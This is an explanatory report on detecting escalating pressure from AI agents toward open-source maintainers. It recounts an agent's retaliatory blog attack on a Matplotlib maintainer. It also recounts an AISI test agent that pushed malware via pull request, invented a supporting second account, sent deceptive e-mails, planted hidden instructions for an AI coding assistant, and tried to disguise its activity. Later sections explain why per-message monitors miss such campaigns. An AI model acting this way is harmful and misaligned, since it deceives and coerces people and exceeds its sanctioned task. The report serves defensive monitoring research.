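# Detecting escalation in an AI agent's repeated dealings with the same people

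## Agents, maintainers and rejected requests

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or an e-mail account, to act over many steps with little or no human approval of each one. Some of those steps are requests to people, who sometimes refuse. The agent can then drop the matter or ask again, whether in the same words, in front of a bigger audience, or with remarks about the person who refused. Detecting escalation means noticing, from the record of what an agent has sent to one person or project, that the pressure on that person is rising.

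Most of the evidence comes from open-source software projects, because their requests, refusals and replies are public and dated. Escalation could also happen in private e-mail, which outsiders rarely see.

### How a request reaches a maintainer

An open-source project publishes its code and invites strangers to improve it. Strangers cannot edit the project's own copy, so they send a pull request, which proposes a change to a maintainer, someone with authority to accept or refuse it. On GitHub, the contributor copies the repository (the project's files and their history), edits the copy and opens a pull request describing the change. Automated tests usually run first. Then a maintainer reads the code, may ask for corrections, and either merges the change into the project or closes the request. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose,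 2026) cites earlier research in which acceptance depended not only on the code but also on the contributor's reputation and past dealings with the project.

Here, a rejection means any clear refusal of a request, from a closed pull request to an instruction to stop making contact. A contributor can keep commenting on a closed pull request unless a maintainer locks the page, and even then can open a new one from the same account. Maintainers may also refuse without explanation. Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-generated work, and in most cases the maintainer gave no reason.

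Some requests never get a decision. Ehsani and colleagues sorted failed agent pull requests by hand and, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found mostly requests that reviewers had abandoned, duplicates, and changes that failed to build or pass tests. The abandoned requests complicate the study of how agents respond to rejection, because silence is not a clear refusal and asking again after silence is rather different from asking again after a no.

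Many important codebases have only one or two maintainers, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026), and many of these maintainers are volunteers. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a volunteer named spf13 reports 118 open pull requests and 243 open issues on Cobra, a library inside the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes, and admits to having reviewed almost nothing there in months. Security reports can take even more attention. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says a report takes two to eight unbudgeted hours. He estimates that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and that some now get hundreds at one time.

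Volunteer maintainers are also exposed because they often reject requests alone, in public and under their own names. A clerk who turns down a request acts for a company, with a manager and perhaps a press office to support the decision.

### Why the same agent and the same person meet again

AI agents deal with the same maintainers repeatedly mostly for mundane reasons. If a project has one active maintainer, that person receives every request. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found at least two agent-made pull requests in 56.1% of the 2,807 repositories it examined. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. Their main result, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), was that a single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's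 work in 78.9% of cases.

The median repository in Raida and Hou's data received one or two agent pull requests in three months, so long histories between one agent and one project were unusual, at least in mid-2025. Much of this traffic also probably comes from developers who started the agent themselves and were waiting for its work. Agents that nobody at the project invited matter more for escalation, and the slop data is closer to that case. The 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 accounts. The typical account opened one, and the busiest opened 52. But an account is not necessarily one agent, and some accounts may belong to people who pasted in machine-written code by hand.

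There are also recorded cases of agents coming back to a maintainer with hostility after a rejection. In the best-known case, an agent allegedly published a disparaging blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its contribution.

### How fast agent contributions grew

Agents opened about 4 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026, according to figures from The Information cited in DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu*. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) takes its figure for September 2026 from GitHub's annual Octoverse report, and adds that agents started more than 40% of all pull requests that month, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect and calls the figure a minimum.

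These figures imply growth of roughly 27-fold in a year if both sources count the same thing, which they may not. ETN's *Microsoftin data* reports that a separate count published by Microsoft, which owns GitHub, rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months. The multiple is similar, but the absolute numbers are very different.

The platform-wide total is also the wrong number for a maintainer to worry about. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, Octoverse covers activity across GitHub and limits only certain rankings to public projects, so the total includes a great deal of private company work. AI World looked at one million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation lists as critical and found agents named as co-authors on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. That share rose fivefold in seven months but is still far below the platform-wide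 40%.

Developers accept most agent work. In September 2026 they merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those with no detected agent, according to @IT's account of the Octoverse data. In February the rate had been slightly lower for agent-started pull requests than for the others. Developers merging the output of their own agents probably account for much of that 90%, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they accept work from a stranger's agent.

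The count of unwanted requests is far smaller and varies widely between repositories. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar word in the title or label. They found 62 opened in January 2026, 342 in May and 335 in July. Only 76 repositories had any, and two of them, the command-line library Click and Hugging Face's Transformers, accounted for about 42% of the total. The method finds only requests that a maintainer marked this way, so the true number is surely higher, perhaps much higher.

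### The rules projects adopted

Projects responded by writing rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories, found AI policies in 245 of them, and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations to their sample. In a wider search, they found 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026.

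Outright bans are the exception. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. The conditions are where the strictness lies:

| What the policy requires or forbids | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| High human involvement: a person who understands, reviews or tests the change | 67.3% |
| Disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
| A human contributor who is accountable for the change | 43.4% |
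| No AI-written comments or discussion | 27.8% |
| No fully autonomous agents | 9.3% (26 policies) |

Two of these conditions affect what happens after a refusal. If a project forbids AI-written discussion, an agent that argues under its closed pull request breaks a rule, however polite it is. If a project refuses autonomous agents altogether, an agent can't meet the objection by writing better code, as a human contributor could if the objection were failing tests. The agent can stop, find a human to take over the change, or try to persuade the maintainer by some other means.

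Enforcement is mostly blunt. Under the policies that Hora and colleagues read, maintainers may close pull requests with little or no review (91 cases) or ban the user (39). The testing tool Vitest labels requests that appear automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. GitHub has added controls that let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once, restrict them to collaborators or switch them off, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026). MacManus reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* (2026) that the drawing tool tldraw and the project Flue no longer take outside pull requests. One maintainer quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) said that the project had just blocked contributors for the first time in its ten-year history.

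These measures limit the volume of requests and access to one repository. A cap on open pull requests doesn't prevent an agent from sending an e-mail or publishing a blog post.

### The four parties

The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it goals and runs it. The model developer is the company or group that trained the model the agent runs on. The platform is the service where the agent interacts with people, such as GitHub, an e-mail provider or a forum. The recipient is the person who gets the request, usually a maintainer in open source.

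The roles can overlap, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell who fills them. Axios notes that OpenClaw, a free program, lets almost anyone run an agent that files reports with open-source projects. A maintainer who receives a report may not know who the operator is or which company's model wrote it. Each party also sees a different part of the record, which matters a lot in deciding who should watch for escalation.

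### Five messages

In a hypothetical case, Dana works alone and unpaid to maintain a small software library for reading dates. An agent sends her five messages in ten days.

| Day | What the agent sends | Does it continue after a rejection? | Does it raise the cost of refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pull request that makes one function faster. Dana closes it, because the project takes only changes that a human contributor can explain. | No, Dana has not yet refused anything | No |
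| 2 | A comment offering an extra test and a review by the agent's operator. Dana says no again. | Yes | No, it tries to improve the request |
| 5 | A comment asking the same question again | Yes | Barely |
| 8 | A post on the project's forum inviting users who want the faster version to comment under the closed request | Yes | Somewhat, since Dana must now refuse in front of her users |
| 10 | An e-mail telling Dana that the agent is writing an article about how she treats contributors, and asking for her comment | Yes | Clearly, since the subject is now Dana |

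Persistence is continuing to seek an outcome after a rejection, by fair or unfair means. Everything from day 2 onward is persistence, including the offer of a human review, which a good contributor would also make.

Pressure is an attempt to change a decision by making the personal consequences of refusing worse instead of improving the request. The offer on day 2 answers Dana's objection and leaves her as free to say no as before. The e-mail on day 10 adds no argument for the faster function and gives her a reason to say yes that has nothing to do with the code. "Attempt" need not imply anything about what goes on inside the model, because a reader can judge a message by what it offers or threatens.

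An interaction history is the time-ordered record of one agent's actions towards one person or project, with the replies. Escalation is an increase in the intensity of pressure over that history. In Dana's history, the pressure escalates between day 5 and day 10. Identifying an escalation requires comparing at least two rows of the table.

Cumulative pressure is the combined burden of many contacts, and it can grow even when no contact is stronger than the last. Suppose the agent never went to the forum and instead repeated its day 5 comment every morning for a month. There would be no escalation, but Dana would still have thirty notifications to deal with.

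In a similar real case, spf13 set Jules, Google's coding agent, to work on two projects and then went on a cruise. Jules apparently kept no memory of its earlier work and could not check which pull requests were already open, so it found the same problems each day and submitted the same fixes. By the end of the trip, more than 120 pull requests were waiting. They contained about five distinct sets of changes, and spf13 had to check that each duplicate really was one before closing it. Nobody had rejected anything, so this did not even count as persistence under the definitions above. Each pull request was reasonable by itself because Jules had found real faults, and the burden came entirely from the repetition.

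Dana's case is harder because the earlier messages change the meaning of the later ones. Journalists often send e-mails like the one on day 10, and asking for comment before publishing is polite. Inviting users to say what they want is normal on a forum. A moderator who saw either message alone would probably leave it up, and reasonably so. But when the messages follow two refusals and an unanswered reminder, the e-mail starts to look like a penalty for refusing a third time.

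The order of the steps alone can't show whether an escalation is justified. A human contributor with a real security fix and an unresponsive maintainer might also go from a private request to a public one to a complaint about how the project is run, and be right to do so. A moderator needs a complete history and criteria for fair persistence to tell that contributor from Dana's agent, and one who sees only a single message has neither.

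## Two recorded cases, step by step

The public records of two cases from 2026 are detailed enough to put the main steps in order. In both, an AI agent failed to get its code accepted into an open-source project. In February, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh after he closed its pull request to Matplotlib. In July, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, one of the institute's agents targeted a real open-source project and pressed its maintainer for more than a day.

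### MJ Rathbun and Matplotlib

Most of the evidence comes from Shambaugh, the person the agent attacked. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the request, the attack and the agent's apology, and he added three more posts under the same main title as new facts came out. The agent's own posts add some details.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. It picked up an open issue (a public note of something a project wants fixed or improved) that proposed replacing a function call with a faster equivalent. In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) reported finding three places in the code where the swap was safe and cutting the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The agent sent the change to Matplotlib as pull request 31132.

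Shambaugh closed it, saying that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands the change is involved. The project had also reserved this issue for beginners, as Shambaugh explained in his second post. He had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to fix it himself, so that a newcomer could learn by fixing it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code to accept from anyone.

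In its next recorded step, the agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It published the post on its own website and linked to it in a comment under the closed pull request. The post accused him of prejudice, and of hypocrisy because Matplotlib had merged his own speed-ups. It attributed the rejection to insecurity. According to Shambaugh, the post presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web.

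*Two Hours of War* soon followed and is essentially a log of the dispute, with a section headed "Counterattack". Rathbun listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons. The next steps included watching whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down", possibly appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers, and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". So after a single rejection, the agent had already published a plan for taking the dispute to more people. The log is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible story after the fact, but the actions in it match the ones Shambaugh describes.

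Shambaugh answered under the pull request. He wrote that the personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off in this case. He added that a comment asking for an explanation would have been an appropriate first response. The agent then apologised in the thread and in a new post.

| Date in 2026 | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Opened pull request 31132 | Shambaugh closed it, on the 10th or 11th |
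| 11 February | Published the attack, linked to it under the pull request and published its log | Shambaugh called the attack inappropriate but did not ban the account |
| 11 February | Apologised in the thread and in a post | Shambaugh published his own account on the 12th, and maintainers locked the thread |
| The following days | Kept sending pull requests to other projects | The operator came forward anonymously, six days after the attack |
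| Later in February | Stopped its activity on GitHub | Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut it down |

The calendar dates come mainly from Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a secondary source, and other reports give different dates. Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* places the dispute over the pull request on a Monday, but 10 February was a Tuesday. Ars Technica withdrew that article because it contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, so it is weak evidence against the wiki's dates.

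The better evidence is the record of GitHub activity that Shambaugh published in his third post. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in, which points to the night between Tuesday and Wednesday. Allowing for time zones, that roughly fits the wiki's dates. It is less certain how quickly the attack followed the rejection. The gap was 30 to 40 minutes according to Longterm Wiki, while the whole dispute, starting with the pull request, took two hours according to the agent's log.

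Accounts of the retreat also differ. Longterm Wiki reports that the agent's attack was removed or renamed after the apology. Shambaugh, writing later, says it stayed up and treats that as a clue to how closely the operator was watching. If he is right, the apology ended the hostile messages but left the most damaging one in place. The attack was also still having an effect. Shambaugh estimates, without a proper count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full thread.

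### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reproduced much of the operator's statement in his fourth post. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and virtual machine, and it ran scheduled jobs to look for mentions of itself, find projects, open pull requests and answer comments. The operator switched it between models from several providers so that no one company would see everything it was doing.

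The operator described supervising the agent with replies five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that the only correction afterwards was "you should act more professional". One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A missing "not" is by far the most likely explanation, because the sentences on either side are denials.

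The operator also released the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw names SOUL.md and the agent reads at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's file opened by calling it a "scientific programming God". The file included the instructions "Don't stand down", "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech", as well as one to push back when necessary. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" contained the Instruction "Don't be an asshole", an order not to leak private information, and the remark that everything else was fair game.

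Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training and no call to attack anyone, and the attack plainly broke one of its rules. Apart from a general encouragement to stand firm, it gave no guidance on what to do when a maintainer says no. That could explain an indignant reply, but the file doesn't fully explain the bigger step of researching a man's history and publishing an article about him.

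It is also unclear who wrote the file. It contains an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. The operator suspected that some changes dated from the agent's early time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But phrases such as "Your a scientific programming God!" look like a person's hurried typing.

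Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent did everything. These estimates are one informed person's judgement and were not calculated.

Shambaugh's case that the agent acted autonomously rests partly on the speed and style of its writing. It produced posts of about 1,000 words back to back, too fast for a person to have researched and written by hand, and they read very differently from the operator's misspelled statement. The agent also worked continuously for 59 hours. This is strong evidence that software wrote the posts, but much weaker evidence about who had the idea, since an operator can send a one-line instruction to a running agent at any hour, and Shambaugh notes that this operator was able to.

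The agent's account doesn't settle it. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes in his third post, the agent wrote that its operator advised it not to waste effort arguing only after the Matplotlib incident. But the agent had also claimed that it deployed itself and gave itself that advice, and Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to rely on.

Much about the operator's part therefore remains unknown. Nobody has published logs of the agent's work outside GitHub or of the messages between the agent and its operator. Outsiders can't confirm whether the published personality file is the one the agent was using that night, which model wrote the attack, or whether the operator saw a draft. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. These gaps matter less for detection than for deciding who is to blame, because Shambaugh received the same messages in the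 same order whoever had the idea for the attack.

### The AISI test

AISI's agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In such an exercise, called a cyber range, an agent has to break through a series of defences and, for example, retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. AISI found that agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

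| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI does not directly state the nine runs for Mythos 5 or the row for the other models, but both follow by subtraction. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public GitHub project.

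The maintainer of that project had nothing to do with the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on Reuters and AISI's technical report, the agent found an internet domain in its test machine's records and learned that the maintainer used the same domain for e-mail. It wrongly concluded that infecting his software would give it control of the target system.

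The agent researched the project's maintainers, created accounts under invented identities and opened a pull request that contained a malware installer. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the request and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent then changed the code and argued with Demir in the discussion thread. It claimed the suspicious part was left over from private testing and kept pressing the maintainer to merge the request.

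A second account then joined the thread, supposedly belonging to a user of the software who had independently reviewed the change and thought it would be helpful. The same agent had created both accounts. Demir told Reuters that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent and that the two accounts' replies made him start to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

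| Step | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened a pull request containing malicious code | Demir warned the maintainer in public |
| 2 | Changed the code, offered an innocent explanation and urged the maintainer to merge | Demir kept up his objection |
| 3 | Used a second account to vouch for the request | Demir doubted himself, then tested the code and confirmed the problem |
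| 4 | No further step in the thread that AISI or SC Media describes | The maintainer closed the request |

Outside the thread, the agent also sent deceptive e-mails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads, and planted hidden instructions aimed at the maintainer's AI coding assistant. AISI describes these as part of the same effort but does not say in its summary when in the sequence they happened. After the public challenge, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

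AISI dates all the unsanctioned activity to 25–28 July. Aviatrix (2026), a security company, reports that the campaign against the maintainer lasted 34 hours, but its summary places the test in August, the month AISI disclosed it. The 34-hour figure fits AISI's dates and is probably right, but it is less reliable than AISI's own counts.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people using a model for hacking. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people. In some runs, staff had also given an agent the wrong instructions, which made it seem, wrongly, that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI thinks this pushed agents towards more extreme methods but wasn't the whole explanation, because agents also broke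 the rules in some runs where they had what they needed.

The classifiers might well have blocked the malicious code if AISI had left them on. It is less clear that they would have flagged the comments in the thread, which contained no hacking.

AISI could not establish whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes treated everything as part of the exercise. Security monitoring, not the messages, alerted AISI to what was happening. On the morning of 28 July, it flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff found the pull request when they investigated. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

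### A sudden attack and a gradual campaign

In the Matplotlib case, Shambaugh's recorded history with the agent before the attack consisted of one pull request and one refusal, so there was no trend to notice. If the wiki's timing is right, a person watching the agent would also have had well under an hour to step in. But once the post was out, it was obviously hostile, since it named Shambaugh in the title and speculated about his insecurities.

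Even so, someone who looked only at GitHub would have missed the harshest language, which was in the article on a different website. The agent's GitHub comment mentioned his "gatekeeping behavior", linked to the article and added "Judge the code, not the coder", as Longterm Wiki quotes it.

Shambaugh then criticised the post, the agent apologised, and Shambaugh recorded no further attacks. The operator's remark about acting more professionally may have contributed to this change, so it may not show that the agent learned from the episode.

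The AISI case is harder to recognise. Contributors often correct code after criticism and sometimes leave test code in by mistake, and users often speak up for a change they want. A maintainer who believed the two accounts belonged to two people would have seen a slightly heated review in which a newcomer had support and a student kept objecting. The supportive comment becomes much more serious once the reader learns the requester wrote it. Invented supporters were already a known tactic, notably in the campaign against the xz compression library.

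The repeated demands to merge are a partial exception. They all came from one account in one thread while a security objection was still open, so a maintainer could see the insistence without knowing about the second account. However, many human contributors are also impatient.

The AISI agent's pressure rose after a public objection that made a refusal likely. For most of this time, the agent was not reacting to an actual rejection, since Demir had no authority over the project and the maintainer's only clear refusal came at the end. A detector that starts counting only when a maintainer closes a request would therefore have missed nearly all of this pressure.

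The invented supporter is also an imperfect fit for the definition of pressure. A false review is mainly deception, because it misleads the maintainer about whether the code is safe. But it also adds pressure, because the maintainer now has to disappoint two apparent users instead of one, and Demir has to disagree with two people in public. The effect on Demir suggests that the added pressure was real.

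It helped a great deal that the code was malicious, because Demir could run it and get an answer that didn't depend on who was more persuasive. If the agent had used the same tactics to promote a harmless change that the maintainer didn't want, the only evidence would have been in the conversation.

### Why two cases give no rate

These cases show that agents can behave this way. They can't show how often it happens.

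The Matplotlib case can't show how often agents escalate, because nobody knows how many had a pull request refused in early 2026 or how they responded. The case is also known because of who the target was. Shambaugh, who called himself a "uniquely well-prepared first target," understood how OpenClaw agents worked and had time to publish a detailed reply. Another maintainer might have said nothing, or given in and merged the code. Giving in would be the most worrying outcome, and GitHub's statistics would count it as an ordinary accepted pull request.

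AISI does report the total number of runs, and nine of the 43 with Mythos 5, about 21%, included some kind of unsanctioned action. Applying that rate to agents in ordinary use would be a mistake, because AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have and the task itself was to break into something. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. In AISI's summary, only one agent carried out the sustained campaign against a maintainer.

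AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere and sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The Matplotlib attack did happen outside testing, though it was far less severe and involved no malicious code. Estimating a usable rate would require many trials of the same situation under realistic conditions, which is closer to what Anthropic attempts in its replay experiments. The count of 19 may be incomplete even for AISI's own tests, because staff are now reviewing past evaluations for comparable behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

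## Why judging each message alone can miss pressure

Most of the comments in the AISI agent's thread could have come from an ordinary contributor, and a filter that scored them one by one would probably have passed them. Many filters work this way. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) noted in *Toxicity Detection* that most published toxicity datasets and models ignored a post's context. Azarafrooz (2026) makes the same complaint about AI agents' guardrails in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*.

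A message classifier is a program that scores the text of a single message without any information about earlier messages.

### The same words, sent first and sent seventh

Suppose Dana gets the comment "Any update on this?" under a pull request she hasn't looked at yet. It's a fair question. But if she has already refused the request and written "please stop", and the same comment arrives as the agent's seventh message, she learns from it that her refusal doesn't count and that the notifications will continue.

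A message classifier receives identical text in both cases, so it has to give both the same score. If Dana sets the alarm threshold low enough to catch the seventh message, the alarm also goes off for every newcomer who asks a polite question. A better model wouldn't help, because the difference between the two cases isn't in its input. Judging other actions one at a time has the same problem. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of copying an image, which is harmless during a backup but malicious when the agent is secretly taking data.

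Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the general limit, while noting that the inequality is a classical result:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad cases a monitor flags and the share of good cases it passes, so a coin toss scores 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the wording of good and bad cases differs. It is 0 if every text is equally likely to come from either group and 1 if no text could come from both. If 40% of the messages in pressure campaigns contain wording that no fair message ever contains, and the other 60% read exactly like fair ones, TV is 0.4 and no classifier that judges each message alone can score above 70%.

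Xu tested nine language models on a different problem, telling from one reply whether an assistant had disclosed another customer's data. When leaked and legitimate values were equally plausible, all nine models performed at chance. A model told to imagine a second run for comparison still scored 50.4%, but giving it a real second run and a rule for comparing the two raised the score to 90.0%. So telling a message classifier to "consider what may have come before" probably wouldn't help much, since a model can imagine a "please stop" before any message.

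Besides lacking information, the models sometimes failed to use the evidence they had. When the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100% and the models averaged 60.9%.

Toxicity research suggests that the meaning of a message doesn't often depend on its history in ordinary online discussion. In one experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, about 5% of comments got the opposite label when raters couldn't see the context. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), which used 10,000 posts, each rated with and without the post before it, also treats context-sensitive posts as rare. But toxicity is different from pressure, and a rater who sees only one earlier post can't tell that a question is the seventh of its kind. Polite repetition probably depends on context much more than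 insults do, though neither study measured this.

### How weak evidence adds up

A single message's wording is often only weak evidence of pressure. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of messages in pressure campaigns and 5% of ordinary messages, and that one interaction history in 1,000 is a campaign. A flag is six times as likely in a campaign, so a single flag raises the odds of a campaign from 1:999 to 6:999, a probability of about 0.6%. A maintainer who banned every account after one flag would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

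Now suppose the classifier flags four messages out of ten. Each flag multiplies the odds by 6. Each unflagged message multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, because it is mild evidence against a campaign. The calculation is

(1/999) × 6⁴ × (0.70/0.95)⁶ ≈ 0.21

and odds of 0.21 to 1 are a probability of about 17%. That isn't enough to accuse anyone, but it is a good reason for a person to read the history. None of the four messages had to be worse than the one that gave 0.6%.

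This calculation assumes that flags on different messages are independent once we know whether the history is a campaign. Real senders have habits, so this is often false. Suppose one ordinary sender in ten is blunt and draws flags on 32% of messages, while the other nine draw them on 2%. The average is still 5%, and a single flag still implies a 0.6% chance of a campaign. But four flags in ten messages now imply only about a 0.9% chance, because a blunt sender produces that pattern about as easily as a campaign does. The same thing happens if the classifier wrongly flags a phrase that the agent quotes in every reply, because all four flags then come from the same mistake.

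Averaging a monitor's scores also hides persistence, because forty scores of 0.5 have the same average as four scores of 0.5. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tried a weighted-average formula on nine handwritten multi-message attacks. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, below the alarm level of 0.7, even though every user message in them had matched a suspicious pattern.

Raising an alarm at any single flag causes too many false alarms instead. With the rates above, and assuming independence again, it would go off in 40% of ordinary ten-message histories. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes the same build-up of false alarms in monitors that checked a model's work step by step. The weakest monitor passed fewer than one in five sound examples.

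False alarms are common in tests of agent monitors. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream monitors flagged safe runs. The share would probably be much higher where only one history in 1,000 is a campaign, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of bad cases.

### A rise needs at least two messages

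The 17% figure is the same whatever order the flags come in. If the four flagged messages came first and six clean ones followed, the agent started badly and calmed down, perhaps because somebody corrected it. If the six clean messages came first, the agent may be escalating.

An increase is a relation between messages, so one message can't show that pressure is rising, even if a classifier scores its intensity perfectly.

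Weak evidence of pressure can add up even when the messages don't escalate, as it would if the agent sent Dana the same reminder every morning. Messages can also become more insistent without any of them being flagged, if each one is polite. A detector therefore needs to track both the total evidence and whether the pressure is increasing.

A single message can describe an escalation, as in "I have asked you twice, and next time I'll ask your users." But the sender may have left out the refusals or made up the earlier requests, so a monitor would still need the record of earlier exchanges to check the account.

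### Where one message is enough

Some messages are recognizable as pressure without any context, such as "Merge this or I'll publish your home address" and the attack post in the Matplotlib case.

Checking each message lets a platform hold a threat before the recipient reads it, even if the sender's account has no history. History-level detection makes sense as an addition because it is needed to catch campaigns in which each message is polite enough to pass. A capable agent may well learn to write such messages.

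### Giving the classifier the thread

A modern language model could read the whole thread along with the new message, and this would settle the "Any update on this?" case. But reading the thread is already a simple form of history-level detection, so it doesn't show that judging each message alone is enough.

Even a model that reads a whole thread can miss pressure, because the thread is only part of the interaction history. The thread under Dana's closed pull request doesn't include the forum post or the e-mail, so the model would see only a contributor who asked, offered to help and followed up once.

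A monitor can also miss pressure that builds across sessions. A session is one continuous run or conversation, and an agent's working context usually resets when it ends. If the monitor resets too, an agent that returns each Monday looks new each time.

Threads can also change after people have read them. The AISI agent edited its earlier activity, and AISI reports that it sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service. A monitor that opened the thread later would have seen the edited version and none of the transfers. It would have needed copies saved at the time to judge what the maintainer faced.

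### What the measurements found

Several studies from 2026 compare monitors that judge a single step in isolation with monitors that use history. They cover hacking, data leaks and hidden instructions, not pressure on a person, so they apply to escalation only by analogy.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) has the cleanest comparison. It had the same model rate an agent's current action given either the current message alone or the full history. Some test cases split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and others planted a malicious instruction in a tool's output. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) compared a model that judged one action with the same model given the three most recent actions. Azarafrooz compared a model that read one session at a time with one that read all the sessions together.

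| Test | What the monitor read | Harmful cases caught | False alarms on harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, split-up tasks | Current message | 78.4% | At most 10% |
| | Full history | 94.3% | At most 10% |
| Pramod and colleagues, planted instructions | Current message | 81.5% | At most 10% |
| | Full history | 99.7% | At most 10% |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Current action | 20 of 38 | 13 of 34 |
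| | Three most recent actions | 22 of 38 | 16 of 34 |
| Azarafrooz, first set | One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| | All sessions together | 23 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Azarafrooz, harder set | One session at a time | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| | All sessions together | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |

Using the conversation history clearly helped detect harmful cases in the tests by Pramod and colleagues, although one model wrote all the test conversations. Judging the current message alone still caught about four in five harmful cases, which is further evidence that single messages can reveal harm.

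The benefit also depended on what the monitor had to judge. When the researchers gave it the full history but asked about the intent of the tasks as a whole, it did no better than chance on planted instructions. The harmless histories contained the same malicious instruction as the harmful ones, and differed only in that the agent had refused to follow it. A monitor for escalation could make a similar mistake by blaming an agent for other people's shouting in a thread.

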